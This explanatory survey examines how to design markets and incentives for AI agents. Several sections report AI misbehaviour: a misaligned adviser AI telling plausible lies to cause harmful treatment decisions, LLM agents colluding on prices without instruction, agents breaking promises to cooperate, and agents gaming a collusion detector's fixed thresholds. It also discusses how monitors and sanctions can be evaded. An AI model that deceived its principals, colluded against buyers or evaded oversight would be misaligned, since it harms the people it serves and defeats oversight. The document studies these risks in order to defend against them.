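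The theory also assumes that the designer commits to the rules in advance. Suppose the designer sets a common limit of 0.71, sees which agents score highly, and then cuts those agents' limit to 0.6. Strong agents that anticipate this will fail the test deliberately. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, criticises the model for keeping the designer's beliefs fixed and recommends markets that correct themselves. It cites a year-long trial in more than a hundred households, where electrical devices bid for power and the price kept demand within the network's capacity. But revising limits in response to what agents reveal gives them a reason to conceal it. The designer could keep the commitment and still allow some adjustment by announcing beforehand how the limits will respond to test results.

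### Using agents to discipline one another

Bergemann and colleagues apply peer scoring to what agents do as well as what they say. In a version of their example adapted to the data-set trade, two inspectors' agents examine a file that is equally likely to be good or bad. Neither finds a flaw in a good file, and exactly one finds a flaw in a bad file. The buyer wants to buy only if both report a clean file, but each agent prefers a sale.

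An agent that finds a flaw knows that the other agent found none, while an agent that finds no flaw puts the chance that the other also found none at two in three. The designer knows this, so it can turn each agent's report into a forecast of the other's report and score that forecast. Honest reporting raises an agent's average score by 2/9 in both cases. An agent that finds no flaw averages 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it invents one, and an agent that finds a flaw scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it.

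The designer can then multiply the scores until this difference outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying. Bergemann and colleagues prove that suitable rewards can get agents to carry out any plan within their abilities, as long as the agents' beliefs about one another differ whenever their private information or aims do. But honesty may not be the only equilibrium, so the agents could still coordinate on false reports.

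The result also requires the designer to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and it assumes that rewards are free and unlimited. That assumption about rewards is plausible in training, where a reward is a number, but in a market the rewards can be very expensive. If a sale is worth 50 to each agent, the designer has to multiply the scores by 225. Unless the buyer also charged the two agents a large fixed fee, it would then pay them a total of 350 for every good data set, from which it gains only 50. If the scores were penalties instead, the agents' operators would need enough money to pay them.

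Another approach, called coupled rewards, makes each agent's reward depend on the other's action. Suppose one agent prefers to overshoot the right action by 0.3 and another prefers to undershoot it by 0.3. With a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, each ends up only 0.03 from the right action. A larger penalty brings them closer. But if both agents prefer to overshoot by 0.3, they already agree, and the penalty does nothing. Two copies of the same model are therefore a poor choice, since they probably share a bias.

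Bergemann and colleagues extend this to opposing biases of unequal size, where a plain penalty on disagreement would draw the agents to the wrong action. Their rewards correct for both biases, which can be inferred from the gap that remains between the two actions. The designer must know exactly how one agent's bias varies with the other's, but need not know the biases themselves. Without that knowledge, this design cannot get both agents close to the right action, and the best way to couple their rewards remains an open problem.

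A weaker AI can also supervise a stronger one if it can tell how biased the stronger one is, for instance by reading its reasoning. How much power the monitor should have depends on its own bias and on how likely the strong agent is to be biased. Suppose the monitor prefers actions that are 0.1 too high, while the strong agent is either unbiased or has a bias of 0.3. If the monitor controls the strong agent's rewards, it will make every action 0.1 too high. The designer should accept this only if the chance that the strong agent is biased exceeds about 12%. Below about 9%, the monitor should only approve or reject the agent, and between those levels it should choose which actions to permit. A more elaborate scheme gets the right action even if the designer knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor chooses the strong agent's rewards from a fixed menu, and if it misreports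 the strong agent's bias, those rewards lead the agent to take extreme actions that the monitor likes less than the right one.

### Delegating to an agent whose alignment is unknown

A designer with no useful test and no second agent must still decide how far to rely on an AI that may be working against them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds of problem can make sense even with moderate misalignment, if the agent is more accurate than the person or can do things the person cannot.

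Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse how to limit such an AI's influence by choosing what information to give it. Their designer must decide which patients to treat, knowing only that treatment would help 40% of them. The payoff is 1 for treating someone who needs it, −1 for treating someone who does not, and 0 for treating nobody. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how that attribute relates to the need for treatment.

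In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The designer treats them and earns 0.4 per patient in the population. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie fits everything the designer knows. The designer treats the larger group, in which nobody needs treatment, and loses 0.6.

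The designer can reduce this risk by providing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If it singles out just under 20%, the AI cannot persuade the designer to treat everyone else, because at least half of the others would have to need treatment, which is more than 40% of the population.

| Patients the attribute singles out | Result if the AI is aligned | Worst result if it is misaligned |
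|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

To get the highest average result, a designer should use the 40% attribute if the chance of misalignment is below one in three, use the 20% attribute if it is between one in three and one in two, and give the AI no information if it is above one in two. These figures are cautious because Fudenberg and Liang consider only an AI that is perfectly helpful and one that does as much harm as it can without contradicting the known facts. A merely careless AI would usually do less damage.

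A buyer could limit an adviser's agent in the same way. Suppose the buyer knows that 30% of the data sets on offer are genuine and lets the agent pick out 10 in every 100. The buyer could gain 10 × 50 = 500 if the agent is aligned and lose 10 × 100 = 1,000 if it is misaligned, so taking the advice is profitable on average only if the chance of misalignment is below one in three. The agent cannot talk the buyer into purchasing the other 90, because at least 60 of them would have to be genuine to make that worthwhile, and the buyer knows that at most 30 are.

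## Allowing for agents that make mistakes

Rules that make honesty profitable depend on an agent being able to work out its best action and carry it out. AI agents sometimes fail at one or the other, so *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants* asks whether the analysis of incentives should include a term for fallibility. There is a good case for including one, because a rule that works perfectly when agents make no mistakes can break down after a single one.

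### One mistake in a long relationship

Suppose the buyer and seller in the data-set example trade every day, and both follow the rule "never deal again after one default". If neither ever errs, the rule works very well. A seller that faked would save 50 once but lose 40 every day from then on, so it never fakes, and the harsh punishment never happens.

Now suppose each agent errs in 2% of rounds, for instance by sending the wrong file or missing a payment. The probability of a round without a default is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so the first default comes after about 25 rounds on average (1/0.0396). The two agents then never trade again and lose a joint gain of 90 per round, although neither tried to cheat.

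A shorter punishment can also deter cheating. If the buyer always discovers a fake after paying for it, a suspension has to cost the seller more than the 50 the seller saved by cheating. Missing one round costs the seller only 40, but missing two costs 80, which is enough. With a two-round suspension, the agents trade for about 25 rounds, stop for two and start again, so they trade in about 93% of rounds. Mistakes make each missed round worth slightly less, but the suspension still costs a cheating seller roughly 70.

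Tit-for-tat, in which each agent copies the other's last move, copes badly with errors. If one agent defaults by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and this continues until another accident changes the pattern. In the long run, each agent cooperates in only half of all rounds, however rare the mistakes are. If each agent instead ignores any given default with a probability of one third, they cooperate about 94% of the time at an error rate of 2%. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this generous version works well against players that have not adapted to errors. Against players that have adapted, a "contrite" version, which accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating, restores cooperation faster.

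People often play this way. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied repeated games in which the experimenters sometimes changed players' intended moves. Where cooperation could be sustained, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

Language models can be much less forgiving by default. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small model, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma while software reversed 10% of their moves. Agents that were told only to maximise their payoff and could not communicate retaliated harshly. After both players had defected, they returned to cooperation only 9% of the time. This rose to 22% when the agents could exchange messages, partly because an agent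 could explain that a defection had been an accident.

Agents that cheat can also use messages to excuse it. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game with a shared resource, letting the agents talk raised a lone deceiver's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered the payoff of each of its three benevolent partners from 2.14 to 1.38.

Apologies from larger models are not much more reliable. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a previous round had gone, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated. In another version, an agent that apologised after a one-sided defection could also pay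 compensation. Apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Claude or Mistral.

A market can instead let a suspended seller return once it has refunded the 100. A seller that faked the data is then 10 worse off than if it had done nothing, so it gained nothing by faking. A seller that made an honest mistake is 60 worse off, but it can recover the loss with two more honest sales.

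### Penalties that sometimes fall on honest sellers

Errors also change the size of penalty that a market needs. Let r be the chance that a seller is penalised despite honest effort, either because its agent delivered faulty work or because the check raised a false alarm. An honest seller now earns 40 − r(P + F) on average, where P is the price it must refund and F is the extra penalty. A seller that fakes earns 90 − s(P + F), where s is the chance that a check exposes the fake. Honesty is at least as profitable when

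(s − r) × (P + F) ≥ K, or equivalently F ≥ K/(s − r) − P,

where K is the 50 that faking saves. Honest sellers also have to earn enough to stay in the market, so r(P + F) can be at most 40, which means that F can be at most 40/r − P.

Suppose the market checks 20% of sales and a check always catches a bad data set. Honest agents deliver a bad data set 10% of the time, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Then r = 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.029. The penalty must be at least 50/0.171 − 100, or about 192, compared with 150 when there are no errors. It can be at most 40/0.029 − 100, or about 1,279. The following table shows how this range narrows as the check becomes less accurate.

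| Good sets wrongly rejected | r | Smallest penalty | Largest penalty | Honest seller's profit at the smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 178 | 1,900 | 34 |
| 5% | 0.029 | 192 | 1,279 | 32 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 247 | 614 | 21 |
| 35% | 0.083 | 327 | 382 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.092 | none works | none works | – |

Once r exceeds about 0.089, any penalty large enough to deter cheats also drives honest sellers away. Checking more sales does not help, because it raises s and r in the same proportion. A penalty can work only if honest sellers are penalised less than four-ninths as often as cheats. Whether they are depends on how well the check tells the two apart and how often honest agents make mistakes. A market that has a problem with cheats may therefore gain more from making the check more accurate than from raising the penalty.

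Repeating the check before imposing a penalty is one way to improve it. If a second check made its mistakes independently of the first, only 0.25% of good sets would fail both. An honest seller's profit would rise by almost 3 per sale, while the extra checks would cost about 0.60 per honest sale, because few good sets would fail the first check and need a second.

The smallest penalty that prevents faking may still leave sellers too careless. Replacing a faulty data set with a good one is worth 150 to the buyer. At a penalty of 192, it is worth only about 56 to the seller (0.19 × 292), whose chance of a penalty falls from 20% to 1%. A penalty of about 690 would raise the seller's gain to the full 150, but an honest seller would then make an average profit of only 17 until its agent improved.

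### What the formal models guarantee

The penalty calculation treats mistakes as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. In quantal response models, agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In the usual version, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(λ × payoff), where λ measures how precisely the agent chooses. An agent with λ = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large λ almost always picks the best action.

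If honesty earns a seller d more than faking, the chance of a fake under this formula is 1/(1 + e^(λd)). At the minimum penalty of 192, d is zero, so the seller fakes half the time. With λ = 0.1, a penalty of 251 makes d = 10 and lowers the chance of a fake to 27%, and a penalty of 368 makes d = 30 and lowers it to 5%. A designer who expects agents to choose imprecisely should therefore set the penalty well above the minimum, but no higher than honest sellers can bear.

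Quantal response forecasts average behaviour, and the forecast can be wrong. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that quantal response predicts errors in both directions equally, whereas people in second-price auctions mostly bid too high. In one human experiment it cites, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below. GPT-4o erred the other way, with 81% of its inaccurate bids too low. An agent that has misunderstood the rules may also make the same expensive mistake every time, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it solved the wrong auction.

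Some models assume a limit on how many participants make mistakes, without predicting what those mistakes will be. Economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's action is best given what the others do. According to *Fault tolerance in large games*, a Nash equilibrium guarantees nothing in general if some participants behave irrationally, although games with many participants are naturally more resilient.

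Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, requires more of the rules. They must work even when up to k of the n players are faulty and nobody knows who they are or what they will do. In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each non-faulty player does best by following the plan if the other non-faulty players follow it, whatever the faulty ones do. The outcome must also stay acceptable when up to k players depart from the plan. With k = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 each player has a dominant strategy, as in Vickrey's auction.

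Eliaz proved that a designer can achieve a wide class of goals this way if there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. This means that all the faulty players plus one sound player must still be a minority. Suppose seven inspectors' agents vote on whether a data set is genuine, and two are faulty. If one of the five sound agents is bribed to vote wrongly, the other four still outvote the three. With three faulty agents, one bribed agent could change the verdict.

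The guarantee covers malicious players as well as confused ones, because it holds whatever a faulty player does. It also covers people who care about something outside the rules. Eliaz gives the example of Israeli Arab voters who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak. However, his theorem assumes that players know one another's preferences, which traders usually do not, and it does not apply to a trade between two parties.

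Computer scientists developed a similar model for networks that nobody controls. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into Byzantine ones, which may do anything, altruistic ones, which follow the rules even when that is against their interest, and rational ones, which break the rules whenever they gain by it. Earlier systems that tolerated Byzantine computers worked only if a limited number deviated, for whatever reason, but in an open network every participant might deviate out of self-interest. Aiyer and colleagues therefore designed a system that keeps working when nobody is altruistic, as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine.

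They used it to build a service in which people store backups on one another's computers. A computer that signs a promise to keep a file and later returns the wrong data has given the others signed proof of its fault, so they can punish it. A computer that fails to answer is harder to deal with, because an outsider can't tell whether the accuser is lying. The other computers refuse to serve it, and they can impose extra work on one that answers late. These punishments must not outweigh the benefit of taking part, for the same reason that the data-set market has a maximum penalty.

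The prototype spread 100 megabytes over ten computers in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data even if three of them failed. The guarantee requires identities that are hard to obtain, and participants that collude count as Byzantine. One intended group of users was 30 co-workers, so the system could tolerate at most nine broken, malicious or colluding participants.

### Making the best move easy to see

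A designer can also reduce the number of mistakes. Vickrey's auction has a best bid, but a bidder has to compare many hypothetical cases to find it. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) identifies rules that don't require this comparison. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where an agent could first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

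Suppose again that an agent's principal values an item at 90. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave, until only one remains and pays the price at which the last rival left. While the price is below 90, leaving earns nothing and staying until 90 can't lose money. Above 90, staying can only lose money. In the sealed-bid version, a bid of 105 might win the item at 60, while a bid of 90 might lose and earn nothing. The higher bid can therefore look better to an agent that doesn't realise a bid of 90 would also have won at 60.

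In Li's laboratory experiment, people played the best strategy significantly more often under obviously strategy-proof rules than under less transparent rules that produced the same outcomes. The difference persisted after they had played each version five times with feedback. The clock auction also partly protects bidders against a dishonest auctioneer. An auctioneer who invents rivals can raise the price, but the bidder's best strategy is still to stay until 90. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer can add a fake bid just below the winner's, which makes honest bidding a mistake.

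Language models can benefit too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced sealed bids with a clock auction, the average shortfall of their four older models dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20. Gemma 3 27B, which had been the worst of the four, improved from $5.30 to $0.30. The agents left at about the right price whether or not their written plans stated the correct rule, which suggests that the format itself caused much of the improvement.

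If a market has to keep sealed bids, a better description can help. When Zhu and colleagues added a short statement that a bid decides whether the agent wins but not what it pays, the average bidding error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, even though none of the 600 plans written under this description repeated the idea. Asking agents to think about their rivals' bids made their plans sound more strategic but raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. A designer should therefore judge a description by how agents bid, not by how well they explain their bids.

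Newer models benefit less from a clock auction because their sealed bids are already almost exact under the standard description. A clock can also introduce a new kind of failure. When Shah and colleagues ran clock auctions with GPT-5-mini, its responses gave the right strategy, but it never completed the price-by-price procedure and so recorded no bids. A market could let such an agent submit its exit price once, but the auction would then be a sealed-bid auction again.

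Some goals also cannot be achieved with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Li proved that no such mechanism can carry out Top Trading Cycles, a standard method for swapping goods, among three or more owners. Where each participant either gets an item or does not, the only obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are essentially variations on the clock auction. A fixed price is a simple example, since a buyer only has to compare the price with what the item is worth to them.

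### When many agents make the same mistake

A second check, a panel of inspectors and a limit on the number of faulty participants all work much better if agents err independently, but agents that run on the same model often do not. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, about 40% of the older models' plans exactly duplicated another plan that the same model had written for the same value and instructions. Asking such a model five times may therefore produce the same answer five times. In the backup service for 30 co-workers, if one model ran ten of the agents, a fault in that model would be enough to exceed the limit of nine faulty participants.

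Using models from different companies does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that better models will not automatically make more varied mistakes.

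Inspection is less reliable when agents make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Suppose an inspector's agent misses 10% of fakes. A second inspector with the same miss rate but independent errors would reduce this to 1%. But if the second missed 60% of the fakes that got past the first, 6% would still get through. A market should therefore measure how often two checkers fail on the same files before it pays for both.

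False alarms can also fall repeatedly on the same honest sellers. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 employers, who used randomly chosen language models to rank applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. In the data-set market, an average r of 0.029 could therefore hide large differences between sellers. A seller whose genuine files failed 70% of checks would have an r of 0.14 and would lose money even at the smallest penalty.

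Faulty work can arrive all at once too. Suppose the market sells 1,000 data sets a day and 10% are faulty. If the faults are independent, about 100 buyers a day receive a faulty set, and the number rarely exceeds 130. If all the sellers' agents run on one model that fails on every file one day in ten, the daily average is the same, but all 1,000 buyers lose 100 each on the day it fails. A compensation fund that can pay 130 claims would cover only 13% of that day's losses. A loss limit on each agent would not help either, since each loss of 100 could be within the agent's limit.

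The market as a whole therefore also needs a limit. It could, for example, pause all sales when six checked files in a row fail. With independent faults and the 5% false-alarm rate used above, 14.5% of honest sellers' checked files would fail, so 200 checks a day would lead to an unnecessary pause about once every 20 months. On a day when every file was faulty, the market would stop after about 30 sales, with losses of around 3,000 instead of 100,000. If check results took an hour, about 40 more sales would go through. A saboteur could also trigger a pause by selling a run of fakes, so the market should count no more than one failure per operator. If it knows which model each agent uses, it can pause only the agents that use the failing model.

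Agents that all resume at the same moment can cause a new disturbance. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe how, in electricity grids on five continents, battery backup units that run self-tests by the clock faintly disturb the grid's frequency every minute. Each unit works as intended, and the disturbance arises only because they all test at the same time. A market can avoid a similar effect by letting agents resume at random times.

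## Dealing with false identities and collusion

A rule that counts no more than one failure per operator works only if whoever runs the market knows which agents share an operator. Inspector panels and per-agent loss limits depend on the same knowledge. One party that secretly runs many agents can get around all three, and so can agents with different owners that act together.

### Reputation in the data-set trade

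The threat of permanent exclusion can keep a seller honest without a deposit, but only if the seller values future trades enough. Suppose buyers discover every fake after paying for it, so an honest seller earns 40 from every trade, while a cheat earns 90 once and nothing afterwards. If the seller values each trade at a fraction d of the one before, perhaps because the next trade might not happen, honesty is worth 40 + 40d + 40d² + … = 40/(1 − d), which is at least 90 when d is at least 5/9. A seller that sees a 90% chance of another order after each trade will therefore stay honest, but one that sees a 50% chance will cheat.

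A good record also makes cheating more tempting, as Gatta and colleagues point out, because customers entrust more business to a seller that has one. If d is 0.9, the seller's future trades are worth 360 to it. Faking an order for seven data sets would save it 350, so it delivers genuine ones, but faking an order for eight would save it 400, so it cheats and gives up its reputation. A market that relies on reputation should therefore limit how much a seller can collect before buyers have seen the goods.

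### Cheats that come back under a new name

Exclusion deters a seller from cheating only if the seller can't return under a new identity. If buyers treat a new identity like an old one, a seller can fake every data set and change its name each time, earning 90 per trade minus the cost of a new identity, while an honest seller earns 40. A new identity must therefore cost at least 50, or reputation won't deter cheating, however much the seller values future trades.

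Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed what a community loses when its members can easily change names. In their model, players meet a random partner in each round, see that partner's public record, and choose whether to cooperate. If nobody can change names, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If new names are free, a rule-breaker can escape this punishment by posing as a newcomer. Established players then have to treat all newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive.

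Friedman and Resnick call this initial distrust of newcomers "paying your dues". When players stay for ten rounds on average, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would earn. They proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved would make little difference in such a population, because somebody errs in almost every round.

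In the data-set trade, the market could require newcomers to accept a low price on their first sale. If that price is 10, selling a fake earns nothing, so a seller with no genuine data gains nothing by taking a new name. An honest newcomer loses 50 on its first sale and recovers the loss with two more. An established seller that fakes a set gains 50 at once, but then loses 50 on its next sale instead of earning 40. It stays honest if d is at least 5/9, so the low first price deters faking as effectively as permanent exclusion would.

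However, a seller with only one data set would stay out. An entry fee of 50 would also exclude it, because a single honest sale earns only 40. Friedman and Resnick add that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may keep out poorer honest players, while a lower fee lets the wealthy misbehave. An operator with thousands of agents could afford a fee that a small honest seller could not.

### One party with many identities

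A cheat can also use many identities at once. An attacker that registers four of the seven inspectors' agents on a panel decides every verdict. Douceur named this tactic in *The Sybil Attack* and argued that large systems cannot prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities.

He argues that neither computing puzzles nor vouching by existing members can reliably keep out false identities. If each identity must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. Unless everyone solves the puzzle at the same time, even one small computer can pass repeatedly under different names. If three existing members can vouch for a new one, an attacker that controls three members can admit as many more as it likes.

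Operators of AI agents differ enormously in computing power, so computational puzzles would be a particularly poor test of whether their identities are separate. The market needs someone to establish who is behind each agent, or at least a way to make extra identities useless.

### Proposals for identifying agents

One proposal is to give each agent a credential that ties it to a verified person or company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities and uses them to praise itself. If every identity can be traced to an accountable person or company, other agents can see that the endorsements come from one source and ignore them. The credential would also let a market exclude a cheat's other agents and count failures per operator.

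However, someone has to verify the principals. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive, and that the verifying authority also has to find and revoke stolen identities. A cheat can still set up a second company or pay someone else to register. A credential that names only the operator wouldn't reveal that the operator had replaced a reliable model with a cheaper one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends that an agent's identity also cover its software version, its permitted tasks and its past behaviour.

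ERC-8004, a standard that came into use on Ethereum in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent without approval. It provides separate public registries for identities, customers' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses by 1 September 2026. Some parties had registered many agents from one address, and others appeared to use many addresses for one agent.

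Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
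| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or task. The standard built-in summary averages the ratings, which can be almost any size. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. ERC-8004's designers expected others to build better scoring systems on top of the registry, but Xiong and colleagues found that the existing ones still depend on the same ratings.

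The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. A shared source is strong evidence of coordination but not proof, since a company might pay the first fees for many genuine customers. Even so, a buyer's agent that trusted these review scores would be relying on numbers that anyone could change for a few cents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting the influence of each funding source, and requiring proof of a purchase. Requiring a purchase makes false reviews more expensive but does not eliminate them, because a seller that buys its own data set loses only the market's fee. With a fee of 5, ten invented reviews would cost 50, no more than the seller saves by faking one data set. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead rates a seller by tracing payments that connect it to a buyer's existing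 trusted network. In its simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the targeted buyers spent in total. A new seller without such connections would presumably start with a low rating, which is another way of paying dues.

Proof of personhood would give each human one credential without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick described an early version called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary issues each person at most one identifier for each market. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person puts a new pseudonym in the envelope, and the intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym, which the intermediary never sees. Other traders can then verify the signature without learning the person's name.

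If proof of personhood gives each person only one pseudonymous identifier, a cheat cannot return under a new one after exclusion, so newcomers no longer need to pay dues. But one person can run thousands of agents, so all of them must share that person's identifier and record. People might also sell or rent out their identifiers, and companies would need a different scheme. Operator credentials are more useful where a buyer may need to recover a large loss, because a pseudonym does not identify anyone to sue. Proof of personhood suits small trades in which privacy matters and exclusion is punishment enough.

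### High prices without an agreement

Even when the owner of every agent is known, agents with different owners can still act together against buyers. Suppose two sellers offer equally good data sets that cost 60 to produce, and one buyer each round chooses the cheaper. Competition would push the price down towards 60. If both sellers ask 100 and share the sales equally, each earns an average of 20 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 99 wins the sale and earns 39, a gain of 19. But if its rival then charges 60 for two rounds, the first seller earns nothing in those rounds and misses out on the 40 it would have earned had both kept asking 100.

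Each seller can work this out alone, so both may keep asking 100 without communicating. Neither has lied or delivered a fake, and inspecting the data would reveal nothing wrong.

Simple learning programs can also collude on prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices repeatedly and learn by trial and error. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. But such programs need long and expensive training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether they would collude in real markets.

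Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or reveal that its competitor was a computer program.

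The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions influenced how far above. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future punishment less of a threat, had almost no effect on prices.

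Fear of price wars was part of the reason. The agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in their plans. But when the researchers replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also responded to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices for several rounds.

In 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, so better reasoning had not removed the problem. These agents' instructions contain no order to collude, so a market operator has to look for collusion in prices and quantities instead.

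### Published sanctions and written instructions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced rules could prevent this kind of collusion. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could produce two goods. The agents could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one good.

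The experiment follows one by Lin and colleagues in which each firm could produce one good for 40 and the other for 50. With the demand in that experiment, each good would sell for about 63 if the firms competed and for 70 if each firm had one good to itself. Dividing the market this way would raise each firm's profit by about 25%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, the market published its sanctions before trading began and enforced them. A simple program, which used no language model, looked for suspicious patterns such as firms changing output together or specialising too much. A first violation led to a warning. Further violations led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum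 of $200, and finally to temporary suspension. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced their fines. Both agents received a notice of their current status in every round.

The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the market's concentration exceeded their levels under competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Published sanctions |
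|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions reduced collusion for all three models tested and for every pairing of them. The written ban lowered the average grade for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. A fine can exceed what agents gain from colluding, while breaking the ban carries no penalty.

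Publishing the sanctions was not enough to make the agents behave from the start. The market issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs, so some of the fall in profit came from the fines themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of publishing sanctions from the effect of enforcing them, because it had no condition with unpublished fines.

The detection program and the researchers' grades both relied on specialisation and market concentration. Agents that learned to collude in some other way, or to stay just below the thresholds, could escape both the fines and a bad grade. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds in this way. They tested only two firms at a time, with no direct communication between them, and used models that newer ones have since replaced.

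### Leniency, sealed bids and random matching

Competition authorities often offer leniency to the first cartel member to inform on the others. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention leniency as a possible remedy for collusion between AI agents but do not test it.

Suppose collusion will bring each of two sellers an extra 200, and each will pay a fine of 300 if caught. Without leniency, a seller that informs gives up the 200 and pays the fine. With immunity, it avoids the fine but still gives up the 200, so it stays silent unless it fears exposure. If the market also pays the informer the other seller's fine, informing brings in 300 and costs 200. The market should pay such rewards only out of fines it has collected. Otherwise an operator could register an agent with no assets,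 have it collude, and collect a reward for informing on it.

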